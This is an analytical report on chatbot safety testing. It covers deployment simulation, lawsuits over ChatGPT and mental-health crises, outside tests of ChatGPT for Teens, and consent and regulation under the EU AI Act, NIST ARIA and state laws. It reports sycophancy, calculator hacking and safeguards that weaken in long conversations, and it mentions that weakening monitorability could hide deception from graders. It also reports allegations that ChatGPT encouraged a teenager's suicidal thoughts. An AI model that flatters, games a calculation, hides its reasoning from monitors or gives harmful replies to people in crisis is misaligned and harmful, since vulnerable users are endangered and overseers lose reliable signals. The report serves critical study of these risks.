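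A new product has no past traffic to replay. A company that adds a voice mode, or opens its chatbot to children, can replay conversations from the old product, but they won't show how people use the new one. Even a new model in an existing product can attract new uses, as people learn that it can do things its predecessor couldn't.

The graders are models too, and they make mistakes. A grader that wrongly flagged one reply in 50,000 would add two false cases per 100,000, more than half of GPT-5.4's measured rate of 3.7 per 100,000 for unsafe replies about self-harm. Checking the forecasts after release does not expose such mistakes, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the rate it is checked against. If the grader misses a subtle lie in the simulation, it will probably miss the same lie in real traffic, and the forecast will look accurate.

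Several graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to judge what it intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. If newer models reason less openly, graders will find fewer lies, and a developer could mistake this for improved honesty.

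Privacy rules and technical limits exclude some conversations from the simulation. OpenAI used conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file. People may well choose a Temporary Chat for their most sensitive questions, where a bad reply could do the most harm. The researchers filtered the real traffic in the same way when they checked the forecasts, so they did not measure accuracy on the kinds of conversations they left out.

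Deployment simulation still cannot reliably detect very rare faults because, as the rule of three implies, even a large sample may contain none. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its experiments at about one fault in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of fault takes more data than measuring a known one. For the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a new fault only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such faults. This let them rule out only new faults more common than about one in 35,000 turns, whereas the rule of three alone would give one in 233,000. OpenAI therefore still uses red teaming and targeted tests for rare, serious harm.

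The list of known faults also has gaps. It includes emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions, but it has no category for sycophancy in general, which led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. The audit might detect a sudden increase in flattery, but only if the auditing model classifies flattery as a fault.

The method also reduces the need for public testing only when a company has already released an earlier model. A company has no conversations to replay until people have used the first version of its product, and those conversations go out of date, so each release has to supply new ones for later forecasts. Users of GPT-5.1 had already encountered calculator hacking by the time OpenAI showed that a simulation could have found it.

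## Consent, harm and the rules for testing on the public

Calculator hacking did little damage to users, since the answers were usually right. Other failures found in use may have contributed to deaths. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Two and a half years earlier, Microsoft had limited Bing Chat's sessions because of a fault in long conversations.

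### The lawsuits

On the day of OpenAI's statement, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued the company. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing.

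OpenAI denies responsibility for the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI argues ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The repeated advice to seek help is evidence that the safeguards often worked, but a model can give the right reply 100 times and a dangerous one later, a pattern OpenAI itself had described.

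Other suits concern the testing more directly. In December 2025 the estate of a woman killed by her son alleged that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overrode safety objections to release a product early. According to Fortune (2025), the estate also alleged that Microsoft signed off on a riskier ChatGPT model in 2024, although it knew that OpenAI had shortened the safety tests. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports.

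The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding in San Francisco. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists it among the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases." According to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), the judge approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, so the proceeding was still at an early stage.

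Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 more suits filed in two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe, and say it moved from one release to the next with too little testing. Florida had sued in June, and Texas also sued in October (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

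Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another lawsuit, brought by the parents of a Chinese national who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. A user in that position is unlikely to notice a bad answer and report it.

All these allegations remain unproven. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement because initial filings often leave out important circumstances. That is a fair point about any lawsuit, but a lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal records, which are probably the best evidence of whether it shortened its tests.

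### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of serious distress. The last column below applies its percentages to the 900 million weekly users the company reported four months later.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
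| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1,350,000 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,350,000 |

The groups overlap, and the figure for messages about suicide also includes less explicit signs. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change significantly as its methods improve, because a detector for something this rare produces many false alarms. The figures describe the users' condition and do not measure ChatGPT's mistakes or show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

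These figures show why a small beta test is poorly suited to finding this kind of harm. Among 1,000 randomly chosen users, a developer would expect only 1.5 to show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, with a 22 per cent chance that none would. The developer would need 200,000 users to expect 300 who did. The developer would learn more from a larger trial, but only by exposing more people in crisis to a model whose behaviour towards them is still uncertain.

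OpenAI can avoid some of this risk with offline evaluations. For each of the three subjects, it has more than 1,000 conversations chosen because models are likely to handle them badly. The next table shows how often GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards on them before and after an update in October 2025.

| Subject | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 27% | 92% |
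| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

These were hard cases, so the first column greatly overstates how often GPT-5 failed in ordinary use. The standard is also somewhat uncertain, since clinicians who judged the same replies agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Still, the results show that a fixed test set could detect much of the problem. OpenAI decided only that October to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. The improvement helped later users, but people in crisis during the previous months had talked to the weaker version.

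OpenAI has also begun to test for dangers that develop over time. In February 2026 it described evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. It later reported that GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39 per cent when the model was given summaries of safety-relevant context.

### Outside tests of ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes tests by the institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, an organization that advises families about technology. The institute had tested ChatGPT with teenagers' accounts shortly before the launch, so it could repeat the same prompts afterwards.

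Three child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts called for a referral to a source of help. The table shows how ChatGPT replied to those 201.

| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any of these, or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
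| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77 to 74 per cent could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 4 points if the two sets of replies are independent. The 10-point fall in hotline referrals is a little more than twice its standard error. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent for depression but rose from 4 to 58 per cent for substance use. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings were not necessarily the cause.

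The institute's reviewers often thought the substance of the replies was good, and ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in the tests. The institute still rated it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, mainly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to help.

The result on parental alerts is the most disputed. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying this made the findings "inaccurate". The institute answered that some accounts had been linked for longer, but it did not say how many.

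OpenAI's objection weakens the evidence about how alerts work on established accounts. But a family that had just linked its accounts would have had the same gap in protection, and OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page later. According to ABC News, Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, which gives it no obvious reason to judge the company harshly.

In the tests, ChatGPT also asked for feedback after a tester posing as a teenager had described four days without sleep and hearing voices. It told the user they were "giving feedback on a new version" and asked which of two responses they preferred. OpenAI would learn little about which reply was better from a vote by someone in that condition, and the request interrupted a conversation in which the user needed help.

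The user was also supposedly a child. OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission but does not verify it at sign-up, and it trains models on teenagers' conversations unless someone opts out. The extra protections also did not reach every child. The institute sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and none of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13.

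### Is a public release an experiment on people?

Medical researchers normally have to explain a trial to its participants and get their consent. Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, argues that society also runs an experiment when it introduces a technology whose risks people can learn only by using it. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he sets out 16 conditions for doing this responsibly, seven of which are especially relevant to chatbots.

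| Condition | How chatbot releases compare |
|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks | Doubtful for Bing Chat, since a small trial had already produced complaints about the same fault |
| The developer increases the scale deliberately | The sycophantic GPT-4o update reached all users within two days |
| The developer can stop or adapt the experiment | OpenAI reversed that update within days |
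| The people involved are informed | They get general warnings, but may not know which version they are testing |
| They can withdraw | Users can leave, but other people affected by the chatbot cannot |
| Vulnerable people have extra protection or are left out | Teenagers have some protection if the company knows their age |
| The developer can reverse any harm or compensates for it | Courts are still considering this |

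Van de Poel does not treat individual consent as sufficient, or even as always necessary. Nobody can describe an unknown risk to a participant, and a technology may affect people who never agreed to use it. Zoë Quinn did not choose to talk to Tay, and the woman whose estate sued OpenAI in December 2025 was allegedly harmed by her son's conversations with its chatbot. For such cases, he also requires approval by a democratically legitimate body.

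Defenders of public release can reply that nobody has to use a chatbot and that the developer warns users it makes mistakes. This defence is reasonable when an adult gets a wrong answer to a trivia question, but weaker when the warning omits the important risk. OpenAI published its explanation of how safeguards weaken over long conversations four months after Adam Raine's death. A warning also helps less when a user is a child or is losing touch with reality, because they may be unable to weigh it.

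Delay also has downsides. People use ChatGPT to learn skills and understand health care, and a chatbot may persuade some people in crisis to get help. People who benefit in these ways do not file lawsuits, so court records show the harms and almost none of the benefits. Nobody has published a reliable count of either. But if each update were rolled out in stages, most users would wait only briefly for whatever improvement it brings.

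There is also a good argument for A/B tests. In 2019 Michelle Meyer and colleagues showed that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. That objection is hard to justify if nobody knows which policy is better, since imposing one without a comparison affects more people and teaches less. The argument does not apply when the developer has reason to think one version is dangerous. OpenAI's testers had only a vague unease about the GPT-4o update, so the A/B test was easier to defend than the later decision to release the update to everyone.

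### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has explicit rules on consent, but they cover only some systems. Article 60 lets developers test certain high-risk systems on people before putting them on the market. These systems are meant for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness or helping judges.

To test a program that ranks real job applicants, a company must register the test and send a testing plan to the national authority, which normally has 30 days to object. The test may last six months and can be extended once by another six. Qualified people must oversee it, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the program's decisions. The company must report any serious incident and either fix the problem or suspend the test.

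Article 61 requires the company to explain to the applicants, before they agree, the test's purpose, length and possible inconvenience, their right to refuse or leave without penalty, and how they can ask it to reverse or disregard a decision. It must record their consent and give them a copy. An exception covers some law enforcement tests where asking for consent would make the test impossible.

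A general chatbot normally falls outside these rules, because its developer does not intend it for a use in Annex III. A public beta does not count as a real-world test under the Act either, because a company that makes a system available in the course of business, even free of charge, has placed it on the market. A company may therefore need documented consent to test a recruitment program on 50 applicants, but not to release an experimental chatbot to 50 million people. The chatbot's developer must still tell people that they are talking to an AI, and data protection law limits what it can do with their conversations.

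Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its life after it goes on sale. The provider must have a written plan, and must collect and analyse performance data rather than wait for complaints. This duty would be useful for chatbot developers, because users report few bad replies, but it also applies only to high-risk systems.

Articles 60, 61 and 72 formally apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as toys and lifts, to 2 August 2028. Article 72 will therefore have little practical effect until those duties apply.

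The Act has separate rules for the models behind popular chatbots. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including through adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. An incident that leads, even indirectly, to one person's death can qualify. These duties have applied since August 2025. They do not require developers to get consent from the people whose conversations reveal a problem.

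### NIST's three levels of testing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried another approach with Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a voluntary programme that began in 2024 and does not license or approve products. ARIA tests each application at three levels. The first is model testing, in which evaluators use prepared prompts to check whether the application does what its developer claims. The second is red teaming, and the third is field testing, in which people use the application as they normally would and evaluators study what happens.

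In the ARIA 0.1 pilot, one application had to discuss television series without revealing the plot, another had to plan meals for people with particular dietary needs, and a third had to give factual advice about places and travel. These narrow tasks made failures easier to define. If someone asks what a series is about and the application reveals who dies in the last episode, an evaluator can mark the failure without having to define good conversation.

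NIST's Contextual Robustness Index combines evaluators' judgements of the conversations with questionnaires that the testers completed. NIST reports the separate measurements as well as the overall score. This could help with a problem like sycophancy, because an application that pleased its users but broke its rules would do well on one measurement and badly on another.

The pilot mainly produced this method of measurement. It did not establish how safe commercial chatbots are, and tests of advice about meals or television reveal little about how an application treats someone in crisis over several months. But ARIA separates questions that a public release mixes, such as whether a safeguard can fail and whether it does fail in ordinary use. NIST also works under federal rules for research on human subjects, which generally require informed consent. Those rules do not usually apply to a company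 that tests its own product with its own money.

### Incident reports and the comparison with medicines

Two American states have passed laws requiring some incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours.

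Legislators designed these laws mainly for disasters. California's definition covers, for example, a loss of control over a model that injures someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A suicide after months of conversation would probably not qualify. Many separate deaths might not qualify either, because they would not form one incident.

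Another California law, SB 243, addresses the harms in the lawsuits more directly. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. In a case like Adam Raine's, this figure would count the referrals but not any dangerous replies that followed them.

Medicine has a more developed system for harms that appear after approval. The last large trials of a drug often involve 300 to 3,000 people and can miss rare reactions, just as small tests of chatbots miss rare failures, so regulators continue to collect reports once the drug is on sale. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction, even if it affected only one patient.

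Voluntary reports miss most adverse drug reactions. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94 per cent went unreported. Users of BlenderBot 3 similarly failed to flag some of its inappropriate messages. Drug regulators partly make up for underreporting with studies of medical records, which can reveal reactions that neither patients nor doctors connected with the drug.

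A chatbot's developer has some advantages over a drug manufacturer. It often has a record of the whole conversation, so it can search for failures that nobody reported, and it can withdraw a faulty version within a day. But it usually cannot see what the user did afterwards. A drug also keeps the same active ingredient, while a developer may change its model several times a year, so safety data on one version may be of little use in judging the next. In addition, a drug is first tested on people who have agreed to take part in a trial, and researchers monitor their health.
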